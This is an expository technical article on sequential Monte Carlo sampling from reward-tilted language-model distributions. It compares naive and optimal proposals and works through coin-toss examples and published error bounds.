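# Optimal and naive proposals in sequential Monte Carlo for sampling reward-tilted language-model outputs

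## Reward-tilted sampling and how sequential Monte Carlo works

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. An SMC algorithm keeps a population of partial solutions, called particles. It extends all of them a little at a time, and after each extension it copies the promising ones and drops others. The method was developed in statistics and engineering under the name particle filtering, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions robot localisation among its earlier uses. More recently, researchers have applied SMC to language models. Each particle is then an unfinished text, and the aim is to generate texts that score well on some measure of quality without changing the model's weights.

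SMC draws the next piece of each text from a distribution called the proposal. The proposal can be the language model itself or a more sophisticated distribution, and the choice strongly affects how many particles SMC needs. Comparing proposals requires knowing which distribution SMC is meant to sample from and how it corrects for the difference between that distribution and the proposal.

### The target

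The base model, π_ref, is a pre-trained language model, used without modification, that generates text step by step. Given a prompt and the text so far, x, it assigns a probability π_ref(a | x) to each possible next step a. We omit the prompt from the notation because it stays fixed. The probability π_ref(y) of a finished text y is the product of the probabilities of its T steps.

A step may be one token (a word or a fragment of a word), a block of tokens, or a whole sentence, and T is the number of steps. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses sentences throughout, since any algorithm that works on sentences also works on tokens. Applying a token-level algorithm to sentences is harder, because a model can compute the probability of every possible next token, but there are too many possible next sentences to list. The theory is simpler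 when T is fixed, but real texts vary in length. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles this by no longer extending a particle once it has produced an end-of-text marker.

The other ingredient is a terminal reward φ(y), a non-negative score of the finished text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give typical sources for it: a model of human preferences, a verifier that predicts whether an answer is correct, or a detector of bad behaviour, for people who want to provoke such behaviour in testing. Multiplying the base model by the reward gives the reward-tilted target:

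π*(y) = π_ref(y) φ(y) / C

where C is the sum of π_ref(y) φ(y) over all possible texts. Between two texts with equal reward, the target keeps the base model's odds. If φ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is just the base model conditioned on being correct, which is how Golowich and colleagues set up their mathematics experiments.

Why aim at this distribution rather than at the single highest-scoring text? One answer comes from the standard objective for aligning a model with a reward r. It asks for a distribution p with a high average reward, less a penalty for straying from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖π_ref), the average under p of log(p/π_ref), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Set φ = exp(r/β). Then

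E_p[r] − β KL(p‖π_ref) = −β E_p[ log( p(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

= β log C − β KL(p‖π*).

The first term of the last line does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p = π*. So the reward-tilted target is the exact optimum of the penalised objective. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large β keeps the target close to the base model. The same objective appears in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) and *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), both about diffusion models, which generate by removing noise instead of appending words. Zhao and colleagues write the reward as exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one.

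For example, suppose the base model generates T binary tokens by tossing a fair coin for each, and φ is 2 raised to the number of ones. Each token independently multiplies the reward by 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so C = 1.5^T. A text with k ones then has target probability (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(T−k), which means that under the target each token is independently 1 with probability 2/3.

The example also agrees with the KL reading, with r as the number of ones and β as 1/ln 2, about 1.44. A model that wrote only ones would get a reward of 1 per token and a KL penalty of 1 per token, for a net of zero. The fair coin nets 0.5 per token. The coin with probability 2/3 of a one nets about 0.585, the highest of any distribution.

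### Why reweighting whole texts fails

Importance sampling is a very simple way to sample the target approximately. The base model writes N complete texts, each text y gets the weight φ(y), and we pick one with probability proportional to its weight. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) presents the same method for diffusion models as the simplest exact algorithm, where "exact" means that the result converges to the target as N grows. If the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs, a few samples get almost all the weight.

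In the coin case with T = 100, the base model generates about 50 ones per text, with a standard deviation of 5. A typical text under the target has about 67 ones, and the base model generates that many or more in roughly one of every 2,300 texts.

Total variation distance is one of several measures of the mismatch. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For a single coin toss, the base model and the target are 1/6 apart (1/2 against 2/3). For 100 tosses they are about 0.91 apart, because "at least 59 ones" has a probability of about 0.96 under the target and 0.04 under the base model. Total variation is a strict standard for a sampler's output. If the output distribution is within 0.05 of the target, the probability of any yes-or-no property of the text is off by at most five percentage points.

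Chi-square divergence is more closely tied to the weights. For a target P and a sampling distribution Q,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)² / Q(y) − 1,

which is the variance of the ratio P/Q when the samples come from Q. Adding 1 gives the second moment of that ratio, the quantity that Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, put at the centre of their account of what the method costs. For one coin toss the second moment is 10/9. Independent tokens multiply, so for T tosses it is (10/9)^T, which comes to about 37,600 at T = 100.

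The effective sample size expresses the same idea as a number of samples. It is one over the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to sum to 1. It equals N if all weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. For large N it approaches N/(1 + χ²). A million fair-coin texts of length 100 are therefore equivalent to about 27 draws from the target.

That figure may be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average, a sample of about exp(KL(P‖Q)) is necessary and sufficient. One of their examples, with two binomial distributions, includes the coin case. The KL divergence there is 0.0566 per token, so at T = 100 the requirement is around 290 texts, up to a factor that grows with the length. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that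 exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ² and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020), however, argues that the variance of the weights also gives necessary and sufficient conditions. The two results use different standards of success. Chatterjee and Diaconis ask when the estimate is close with high probability, while Sanz-Alonso and Wang control the worst-case error over large classes of quantities to estimate, and rare, enormous weights strongly affect the variance. The dispute hardly matters for long texts, because both counts grow exponentially in T. At T = 1,000 they are about 10^25 and 10^46.

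The cause is a small mismatch at every step, which compounds. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) makes the same point about rejection sampling, a relative of importance sampling, where a bound of M on one coordinate becomes M^d over d coordinates. Importance sampling fails when the reward depends on many steps and the base model is slightly off at each of them. Multi-step reasoning is a plausible example. Length alone does not cause the failure. In the coin case, if φ rewarded only the first token, the second moment would stay at 10/9 however long the text was. This supports Agapiou and colleagues' complaint that the usual talk of a "curse of dimensionality" is empty until someone says which dimension is meant.

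### The value of a partial text

Importance sampling uses the reward only after a text is complete. A coin text with 15 ones in its first 50 tokens is already unlikely to earn a high reward, but the method still generates the rest of it. Acting earlier requires a score for unfinished texts.

The right score is the exact value function V*. For a partial text x, V*(x) is the expected terminal reward when the base model completes the text from there. If φ marks correct answers, V*(x) is the base model's chance of reaching a correct answer from x. At the end of the text V* equals φ, and for the empty text it equals C. In between it obeys a recursion:

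V*(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a | x) V*(xa)

where xa is x followed by the step a. In words, the value of a prefix is the base model's average over the values one step further on.

Summing π*(y) over all completions y of a prefix x gives π_ref(x) V*(x) / C, so the target's distribution over prefixes is the base model tilted by V*. Dividing the expression for xa by the one for x gives the target's next-step probability, π_ref(a | x) V*(xa) / V*(x). Anyone who knew V* could therefore sample the target exactly, one step at a time, with a single particle.

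For the coins, V* has a formula:

V*(x) = 2^(ones so far) × 1.5^(steps left).

When T = 3, the empty text has value 1.5³ = 3.375. The prefix 1 has value 2 × 2.25 = 4.5, and the prefix 0 has value 2.25. These two values average 3.375, which matches the recursion. Under the target, the probability that the text starts with 1 is 0.5 × 4.5 / 3.375 = 2/3.

Real language models have no such formula for V*, because it is an average over every possible continuation, so samplers use an approximation V̂, called the twist. The twist may be a process reward model, which is a network trained to score partial solutions. Golowich and colleagues also mention using a language model as a judge. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the value during sampling by having the model write several continuations and averaging their rewards, which requires extra generation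 but no training. Whichever method is used, V̂ must equal φ on finished texts.

A twist defines an intermediate target for each length t, the distribution over partial texts of t steps proportional to π_ref(x) V̂(x). With V̂ = V*, these are the true prefix distributions of the target, but with a cruder twist they may be very different. He and colleagues, for instance, define intermediate targets by applying the reward directly to the unfinished text. This does no harm in the coin example, because the reward so far, 2^(ones so far), differs from V* only by a factor shared by all prefixes of the same length, which normalisation removes. It could be useless for a computer program that must pass a test, since half a program may receive no reward however good it is.

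Chi-square divergence also measures how far off a twist is. Golowich and colleagues show that the divergence between the true prefix distribution and the one built from V̂ equals the product of the averages of V̂/V* and V*/V̂ under the target, minus 1. Errors in both directions count, but only on average, so the divergence can be small even if the twist is badly wrong about a few partial texts that are rare under the target.

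Having a twist does not guarantee efficient sampling. Zhu and Lu consider every algorithm that can draw next steps from the base model and look up V̂ on partial texts, assuming only that V̂ changes by at most a factor of L per step. Any such algorithm that always gets within total variation 1/3 of the target needs time growing at least as fast as L^(2T/3) in the worst case. This includes SMC, which can avoid exponential time only when V̂ is informative about how texts will end.

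### The algorithm

SMC moves a population of N particles from one intermediate target to the next. All particles start as the empty text. Each round then goes as follows.

1. For every particle x, draw a next step a from the proposal q(a | x) and append it.
2. Give each extended particle an incremental weight w.
3. Draw N particles from the extended ones, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Heavy particles tend to leave several copies and light ones tend to vanish. The new particles all count equally.

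In step 3 of the last round, the algorithm instead draws just one finished text, with probability proportional to its final weight, and outputs it. Zhu and Lu resample at the start of each round, which gives the same loop divided into rounds at a different point.

The weight has to repair the gap between how the particles came about and how they ought to be distributed. Suppose that before the round they follow the intermediate target, proportional to π_ref(x) V̂(x). After step 1 the extended particles follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(x) V̂(x) q(a | x). The next intermediate target is proportional to π_ref(x) π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

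w = [ π_ref(a | x) / q(a | x) ] × [ V̂(xa) / V̂(x) ].

The first factor corrects for the proposal's bias relative to the base model. The second measures how much more or less promising the new step has made the text. The method can be used without knowing the normalising constants of the two intermediate targets, because they are the same for every particle and cancel when the weights become probabilities.

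Suppose the coin example uses V* as the twist and a proposal that draws a 1 with probability 0.6. A particle that draws a 1 gets the weight (0.5/0.6) × (4/3) = 10/9, and one that draws a 0 gets (0.5/0.4) × (2/3) = 5/6. If five particles draw three ones and two zeros, the expected counts under this proposal, the ones have a total weight of 10/3 and the zeros 5/3. Resampling then picks a 1 with the correct probability of 2/3 instead of the proposal's 0.6.

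Zhao and colleagues point out that SMC without resampling reduces to importance sampling. When we multiply one text's weights over all T rounds, the V̂ ratios telescope. Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only φ(y) and the constant V̂(empty text) remain. Up to that constant, the product is π_ref(y) φ(y) / q(y), the ordinary importance weight of a whole text. So unless the proposal uses V̂, the twist affects the result only through resampling, which moves computation from poor prefixes to good ones before the text is complete.

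Resampling is random, so it adds noise, and repeated copying leaves many particles with the same opening. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size drops below a threshold, and otherwise keep multiplying the weights from step to step. The five coin particles have an effective sample size of 4.9, so with a threshold of half of N, for example, they would not be resampled. However, the effective sample size is computed only from the weights of existing particles, and those weights can be nearly even when no particle has found the high-value region. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly criticize using the observed variance to judge whether importance sampling has converged.

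With finitely many particles, the output follows the target only approximately, so Golowich and colleagues measure success by the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of the output text over repeated runs. For any N, the product of the average weights from all the rounds is an unbiased estimate of C (with the twist of the empty text set to 1). Zhao and colleagues stress that this holds for any intermediate twists. A poor twist reduces accuracy at a given N, but it doesn't change what the algorithm converges to.

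There is some direct evidence that working step by step helps. Golowich and colleagues built a test in which the base model is a language model under one prompt and the target is the same model under another, so they could sample the target directly for comparison. With between 2 and 128 particles, SMC consistently came closer to the target than best-of-N, which draws N whole texts and keeps the one with the highest reward. This comparison slightly favors SMC, because best-of-N isn't designed to match a distribution. SMC also came closer to the target than sequential importance sampling with the same twist.

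Once V̂ is fixed, the only free choice in the weight formula is the proposal q. The naive proposal sets q = π_ref, which makes the first factor 1. The optimal proposal draws a in proportion to π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa), so it accounts for the twist before the step is chosen. Sampling from it exactly requires computing V̂(xa) for every step a the model might take.

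## The naive proposal and the spread of its weights

With the naive proposal, which is the base model itself, the incremental weight reduces to

w = V̂(xa) / V̂(x).

A particle's weight is therefore the factor by which its latest step changed its estimated value. Zhao and colleagues call this proposal the most straightforward. SMC with this proposal is called the bootstrap filter in the older literature on particle filters. A filter estimates a hidden state, such as a ship's position, from a series of noisy observations, and the bootstrap filter proposes the next state without using the latest observation. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2015) criticises it for this. In text generation, V̂(xa) corresponds to the observation, and it affects whether a step survives resampling but not which steps the model generates.

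The great advantage of the naive proposal is that the sampler only needs to draw from the base model. It never has to compute the model's probabilities, because they cancel in the weights. This matters when a step is a whole sentence or when the model's interface returns only text. The old score V̂(x) is reused from the previous step, so each particle needs one draw and one new score per step, or NT of each for a full run.

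*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) applies this set-up to mathematics problems, using a language model to extend the particles and a process reward model to score them. With only four generated solutions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters became more accurate than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. As computation increased, the method's accuracy also improved 4 to 16 times faster than that of deterministic search.

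Some practical versions use a different weight. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes a sampler that resamples with a softmax of the current scores, exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1. Low-scoring particles can survive this, whereas beam search always keeps the top scorers. The softmax uses only the new score, without dividing by the old one. Over many rounds, the scores a text has received multiply together, so the sampler favors texts that score well at every step. This may be a sensible goal, but it differs from the reward-tilted target, and the results below assume the ratio V̂(xa)/V̂(x).

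### Two sources of variance

Resampling corrects for unequal weights, which arise for two reasons. First, the base model samples the next step at random, and some steps are better than others. Second, the twist may be inaccurate for the parent text, which tends to make the weights of all that parent's possible next steps too high or too low.

The law of total variance separates the two. Let Z(x) be the one-step normaliser, the average of V̂(xa) over the base model's possible next steps a. The average weight of a parent x is then Z(x)/V̂(x), and

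Var(w) = E[ Var(w | x) ] + Var( Z(x)/V̂(x) ).

The first term is the variance from the random step, averaged over parents. The second is the variance between parents. If V̂ = V*, the recursion for V* makes Z(x) equal to V̂(x), so every parent has an average weight of 1 and the second term is zero. *Particle filters for high-dimensional geoscience applications* (2018) uses the same law to find how much a proposal can reduce the variance.

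Changing the proposal can only affect the first term, because the correction factor π_ref/q keeps a parent's average weight at Z(x)/V̂(x) for any proposal that can produce every step the base model can. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) therefore evaluates a one-step proposal only by the variance over the newly drawn step.

The first term remains even with a perfect twist. When V̂ = V*, the weight equals π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), the ratio of the target's next-step probability to the base model's. The weight's variance is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only if the base model matches the target at that step.

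In the coin example with V̂ = V*, a particle gets weight 4/3 if it draws a 1 and 2/3 if it draws a 0. The weights have mean 1 and variance 1/9, and all of the variance comes from the toss.

To illustrate the second term, suppose that the twist is exact except at one length, where it overrates texts that begin with 1 by a factor of 1.25 and underrates the rest by the same factor. If the population follows the target, two thirds of the particles begin with 1. When they reach that length, parents that begin with 1 have an average weight of 1.25 and the others 0.8. The variance rises to 0.184, of which 0.139 comes from the toss and 0.045 from the twist. In the next round the factors swap, so the weights correct the error on average. But by then resampling has deleted some good particles that began with 0 and cannot restore them.

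### The coins with and without resampling

Without resampling, SMC is importance sampling, and its weights here have a second moment of (10/9)^T. At T = 20 this is about 8.2, so 32 particles are about as useful as four draws from the target. At T = 100 it is about 38,000, so 32 particles are almost useless.

With resampling, we can calculate the output distribution exactly, as Golowich and colleagues do for a family of examples that includes this one. In a given round, let A be the number of particles that draw a 1. A is binomial, with N tosses and probability 1/2. The ones have a total weight of 4A/3 and the zeros 2(N − A)/3, so the ones' share of the weight is

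(4A/3) / (4A/3 + 2(N − A)/3) = 2A/(N + A).

The tosses are independent of the texts that the particles already carry. Each token of the output is therefore independently 1 with probability

p_N = E[ 2A/(N + A) ].

For N = 1 this is 0.5, because a lone particle always survives whatever its weight, so SMC reproduces the base model. For N = 2, the number of particles that draw a one is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the ones' share of the weight is then 0, 2/3 or 1. The average share is 7/12, or 0.583, compared with a target probability of 2/3. The table gives the resulting total variation distance from the target for whole texts.

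| N | p_N | Error at T = 20 | Error at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.647 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Resampling brings the output much closer to the target. If the base model generates 32 whole texts of 100 tokens, the one with the most ones has about 60 on average, so no method of choosing among them can average more than that. SMC with 32 particles outputs a text with 66.2 ones on average, compared with 66.7 under the target.

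It does reduce the variety within a single run, though. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* warns that with a poor proposal, the surviving particles quickly trace back to a single ancestor. The chance that two resampled particles have the same parent is one over the effective sample size. For 32 coin particles that is about 3.5% per round, so after 20 rounds two survivors share an ancestor from the first round about half the time. Most of this comes from the randomness of resampling, since even weights would still give 47%, but larger weight variance speeds up the loss of variety. This loss matters most to users who want many different finished texts from one run, and less to those who want just one.

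### Why a perfect twist is not enough

It may seem odd that p_N falls short of 2/3 at all. The twist is exact, and the weights are the correct ones.

The bias arises because SMC normalises the weights across particles. Before normalisation there is no bias, since the average over all N particles of "weight if the token is 1, otherwise zero" has an expected value of 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3 for any N. But resampling requires probabilities, so SMC divides each weight by the round's average weight, which depends on the tokens the other particles drew. When a round has many ones, the average is high and each 1 counts for less, and when it has few, the average is low and each 0 counts for more.

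With two particles, for example, a round in which both draw a 1 has a total weight of 8/3, and a round in which both draw a 0 has a total weight of 4/3. The first round should count twice as much as the second, but normalisation makes them count the same, so zeros are too common in the output. Golowich and colleagues describe this as interference between particles.

The shortfall is small for one token. They prove that p_N is at most 2/3 − 4/(27N), and this bound is very close to the true value for large N. But the shortfall is in the same direction for all T tokens, so the output has about 4T/(27N) too few ones. Under the target, the number of ones has a standard deviation of about 0.47√T, so the ratio of the total shortfall to the standard deviation is proportional to √T/N. With 32 particles, the error rises from 0.02 at T = 20 to about 0.38 at T = 10,000.

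Golowich and colleagues state the result as a lower bound (their Proposition C.8): there are problems with V̂ = V* in which SMC with N particles has a total variation error of at least

c × min(1, √T/N)

for some constant c > 0. To get below a small fixed error, N must grow at least as fast as √T, however good the twist is. Their published construction omits the factor of 1.5 per remaining step from the values and gives the empty text a value of 0. Using the normalised values of the coin example instead fixes both problems and leaves the resampling probabilities unchanged.

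The bound applies to SMC with the naive proposal. It does not measure the difficulty of the problem, since the optimal proposal samples the coin target exactly with one particle. The √T arises because the naive proposal draws steps first and weights them afterwards.

### A guarantee based on coverage

The coin example is unusually simple. For other problems we need an upper bound on the error, and Golowich and colleagues give one in terms of two quantities that correspond roughly to the two sources of variance.

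One is action-level coverage, C_act, the smallest number such that V*(xa) ≤ C_act V*(x) for every partial text x and every step a that the base model can take. Because V*(xa)/V*(x) equals π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), C_act bounds the factor by which the target can raise the base model's probability of a next step. In the coin example C_act is 4/3. Suppose instead that a proof can only succeed if its next sentence introduces a certain lemma, and that the base model introduces it 1% of the time. The target always introduces it, so C_act is at least 100. If 32 particles reach this point, there is a 72% chance that none of them introduces the lemma, and resampling can't add it because resampling only copies existing particles.

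The other quantity is the error of the twist, measured as before by the chi-square divergence χ²_t between the true prefix distribution at length t and the intermediate target. Theorem 3.2 of the paper then says that

error ≤ √(C_act/N) × ( T + √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_{T−1} ).

The proof starts from the normalisation problem. Let W be V̂ of the empty text times the product of each round's average weight, and let ν(y) be the share of the final weight on the text y. Both vary from run to run. The average of W × ν(y) over runs is exactly C π*(y), where C is the normalising constant of the target. Weighting runs in proportion to W would therefore make the output distribution exactly π*. SMC weights all runs equally, so its error depends on how much W varies and is at most E|W − C|/(2C).

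The rest of the proof bounds that variation round by round. It tracks W multiplied by the particles' average ratio of V* to V̂. This product starts at C, ends at W and has no tendency to drift up or down. In each round, the change comes from averaging N independent draws, so its typical size is proportional to 1/√N. Coverage limits how much the random steps contribute to the change, and the chi-square divergence limits how much misjudged parents contribute. Adding up the sizes of T such changes gives the theorem.

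For the coins the divergences are zero, and the bound is T√(4/(3N)). At T = 20 and N = 32 it is 4.1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 through the theorem needs about 53,000 particles, although six are enough by the exact formula.

Part of the slack comes from adding up the sizes of the changes, as if ups and downs never cancelled. They do cancel in the variance of W, but studying that instead fails in general, because events too rare to have much effect on SMC's output can still make the variance huge. Golowich and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which the base model chooses between two texts at the first step and has no further choices. Both texts have reward 1, but one has a tiny probability, 2^(−T/2). The twist doubles its estimate for the rare text at every step until halfway through, then halves it back down to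 1. At T = 40 with 32 particles, the variance of the running product reaches at least 32,000. The chance that any particle is the rare text is about 0.00003, and otherwise all the weights are equal and the output is fine.

Chi-square divergence has a similar weakness, since a few badly underrated prefixes can make it infinite. A second version of the theorem handles this by bounding the error, for any M ≥ 1, by T√(M C_act/N) plus the probability, summed over lengths, that the target makes a prefix at least M times as probable as the twist's intermediate target does. Rare mistakes then add to the bound only in proportion to their probability, but adding particles does not reduce the second term.

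Golowich and colleagues tested whether coverage and twist accuracy matter for real language models. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on their task where the base model and the target are the same model under different prompts, and ran 32 particles on 50 variants of a story-writing prompt. In one experiment they used the exact value function and varied the target, so that only the random next step could spread the weights. In another they gave the base model and the target the same prompt and supplied a faulty twist, so that the twist caused all of the spread. Sampling error clearly rose as coverage worsened in the first experiment and as the twist became less accurate in the second.

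However, they had to measure both quantities by KL divergence, because the worst-case coverage was "extremely large and essentially impossible to compute" and the estimates of chi-square divergence were too noisy. The chi-square values they did see were also far larger than the number of particles, which makes the bound vacuous at that scale. So the theory seems to identify what makes SMC harder, but it does not give the number of particles a user should run.

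### A guarantee based on the ratio bound

Zhu and Lu start from two worst-case assumptions about the twist. The ratio bound L is the largest factor by which V̂ can rise or fall in one step. The Bellman error ε says how far V̂ can be from satisfying the recursion for V*: for every partial text, the ratio between V̂(x) and the one-step normaliser Z(x), whichever way up, is at most 1 + ε. A perfect twist has ε = 0. Their Theorem 5.1 says that SMC with the naive proposal has a total variation error of at most δ if

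N ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

The proof bounds how much the rest of the run can depend on which particle SMC has at a given step. It takes two particles of the same length and compares the expected products of their weights from that step to the end. Their current weights can differ by a factor of up to L², since each lies between 1/L and L. Later weights matter much less, because the expectation averages over the remaining steps and leaves only the Bellman error, at most (1 + ε)² per round. The bias from one round is at most the cube of the combined ratio, divided by 2N. Cubing L² gives L⁶, and summing over the rounds gives the factor T.

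This bias shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N because, although the particles may over-represent some texts and under-represent others within a round, to a first approximation these deviations average out over repeated runs, and only their squares leave a bias. The theorem therefore has a better dependence on accuracy than Theorem 3.2 of Golowich and colleagues. When ε is zero, it requires a number of particles proportional to T/δ instead of T²/δ².

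In the coin example V̂ rises by at most 4/3 and falls by at most 3/2, so L = 3/2. With T = 20, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0, the theorem requires about 1,140 particles, which is much better than 53,000 but still a very loose bound. The exact calculation gave an error near 0.02 with only 32 particles, well below the 0.1 that the theorem guarantees with 1,140.

Part of the gap arises because L² allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2.25, while the example's weights, 4/3 and 2/3, differ by a factor of 2. Using 2 and keeping a small term that the proof drops lowers the requirement to 600. Most of the rest comes from treating each round's bias as if it added the largest possible error to the final output. In the coin example, random variation in the number of ones hides much of the shift, so the true error grows like √T rather than T.

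The factor for the Bellman error can be far larger. At T = 20 it multiplies the requirement by about 260 if ε is 0.05 and by about 52,000 if ε is 0.1. Zhu and Lu therefore concentrate on twists whose Bellman error is of order 1/T, for which the factor stays bounded as texts get longer. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because their lower bound on running time is L^(2T/3) when only L is known and still (1 + ε)^(2T/3) when the Bellman error is bounded too. The exponent in the upper bound is about nine times as large, which leaves a wide gap between the bounds.

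The Bellman error can also be large for a good twist. Scoring a coin text by its reward so far, 2^(ones so far), gives the same normalised weights as V*, so SMC behaves identically. But V̂ is now too low by a factor of 1.5 at every step, so ε = 0.5 and L = 2, and the theorem's bound is nearly 10^24 particles. Since such factors do not affect the algorithm, we can rescale the twist at each length before applying the theorem, and we should choose the scale that gives the smallest bound. The chi-square divergences in the other theorem do not need rescaling, because they compare normalised distributions.

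A more serious limitation is that L counts falls in value as well as rises. If a verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0.001 to a wrong one, a nearly finished solution with an estimated value of 0.5 can drop to 0.001 in its last step, so L is at least 500 and L⁶ is more than 10^16. If wrong answers get zero, L is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Action-level coverage limits only rises, and the rise from 0.5 to 1 is a factor of 2. For tasks with right and wrong answers, coverage is therefore a more informative measure of how hard the problem is for the naive proposal, even though the coverage theorem has the worse dependence on T and δ.

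## What the optimal proposal is and in what sense it is optimal

The naive proposal ignores the twist when it draws a step. The optimal proposal uses the twist in the draw itself. It multiplies the base model's probability of each next step by the twist of the resulting text, and then rescales the products to sum to 1:

q*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa) / Z(x).

The denominator is the one-step normaliser, Z(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa). In the earlier proof example, the base model introduces the needed lemma 1% of the time. If the twist is 0.5 when the next sentence introduces the lemma and 0.001 when it does not, the optimal proposal introduces the lemma about 83% of the time. In the coin example with V̂ = V*, the optimal proposal draws a 1 with probability 2/3, the same probability as the target.

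### The weight and its variance

Substituting q* into the formula for the incremental weight gives

w = [ π_ref(a | x) / q*(a | x) ] × [ V̂(xa) / V̂(x) ]

= [ Z(x) / V̂(xa) ] × [ V̂(xa) / V̂(x) ]

= Z(x) / V̂(x).

The new step a cancels, so every possible continuation of x gets the same weight. This happens because the proposal already draws the promising continuations more often, in the right proportion. For a given parent x, the variance of the weight is therefore zero, the lowest possible.

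The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also shows that no other proposal does as well. Fix a parent x and write c(a) for π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa), so that the c(a) sum to Z(x). Under a proposal q the weight is c(a) / (q(a) V̂(x)). Its mean is Z(x)/V̂(x) for every q that can produce all the steps with c(a) > 0, so comparing variances amounts to comparing the sums Σ c(a)²/q(a). Cauchy–Schwarz gives

Z(x)² = ( Σ_a [c(a)/√q(a)] × √q(a) )² ≤ ( Σ_a c(a)²/q(a) ) × ( Σ_a q(a) ) = Σ_a c(a)²/q(a),

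with equality only when c(a)/q(a) is the same for every a. That means q is proportional to π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa), which is the optimal proposal.

Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu proved this result for particle filters in 2000, in *On Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Bayesian Filtering*. In their setting, the optimal proposal draws the next hidden state using the newest observation, which the bootstrap filter's proposal does not use. Zhao and colleagues state the language-model version as their Proposition 3.3 and call q* the twist-induced proposal. They prove it by minimising the variance, with a Lagrange multiplier to constrain the probabilities to sum to 1.

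The same algebra gives the exact cost of using any other proposal. The weight under q is Z(x)/V̂(x) times the ratio q*(a | x)/q(a | x), so

Var(w | x) = ( Z(x)/V̂(x) )² × χ²(q*‖q).

For the coins with V̂ = V* and the naive proposal, this is the chi-square divergence between a coin with probability 2/3 and a fair coin, which equals the 1/9 found earlier.

The variance between parents remains, as it does with any proposal. In the earlier example of a twist that is wrong by a factor of 1.25 at one length, switching to the optimal proposal cuts the variance at that length from 0.184 to 0.045.

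### Resampling before drawing

With the naive proposal, the sampler can't compute a particle's weight until it has drawn the particle's next step. The optimal proposal gives a weight, Z(x)/V̂(x), that depends only on the existing text, so the sampler can weight and resample the parents before drawing a new step for each survivor. This arrangement is known in the particle-filter literature as the fully adapted filter.

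Whether the sampler draws or resamples first doesn't change the distribution of any single particle after the round, but it does affect how alike the particles are. If the sampler draws first, all copies of a particle carry the same new step, whereas if it resamples first, each copy draws its own. Suppose 32 coin particles resample in every round. In either order, an average of 21.3 of their newest tokens are ones. The standard deviation is 2.7 if the sampler resamples first and 3.7 if it draws first, so drawing first almost doubles the variance.

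Resampling before the draw also saves computation in the last round. Because SMC outputs a single text, it can pick one parent in proportion to the weights and draw one final step, instead of drawing N final steps and discarding all but one. Zhu and Lu's version of the algorithm resamples after the draw, so it loses both advantages.

The cancellation can fail only at the last step, which has to use the terminal reward φ. φ may come from a separate reward model that takes too much compute to run on every possible last token. Zhao and colleagues then use an approximation to φ in the proposal and correct for it by multiplying the last weight by φ divided by the approximation. This factor depends on the token drawn, so in that round the draw has to come before the final selection.

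### Optimal over several steps

The proof above concerns the weight from a single step. If a sampler resamples only occasionally, its particles carry the product of the weights since the last resampling, and the one-step optimal proposal does not generally minimise the variance of that product.

Zhao and colleagues derive the optimal proposal for a block of c steps. The V̂ ratios inside the block telescope, leaving only the twists at its two ends, so the earlier argument applies to the whole block. The optimal proposal draws a block b with probability proportional to π_ref(b | x) V̂(xb). If the block is the entire text, the twist at its end is φ, and the optimal proposal is the reward-tilted target.

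A block of two steps shows how this differs from the one-step rule. Summing over the second step, the block proposal draws the first step a with probability proportional to

π_ref(a | x) Z(xa),

whereas the one-step proposal uses V̂(xa) in place of Z(xa). The block proposal thus judges a by the average twist one step further on. If the twist obeys the recursion for V*, Z(xa) equals V̂(xa) and the two rules agree. If not, the one-step proposal takes the twist's current estimate at face value, even when the next estimates will contradict it.

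The block proposal is rarely practical because its normaliser is a sum over all possible blocks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token blocks.

### Globally optimal

Zhao and colleagues also define a whole SMC procedure as optimal if the weights accumulated over any stretch of steps are the same for every text. Resampling is then unnecessary, and the product of the average weights equals the normalising constant C on every run.

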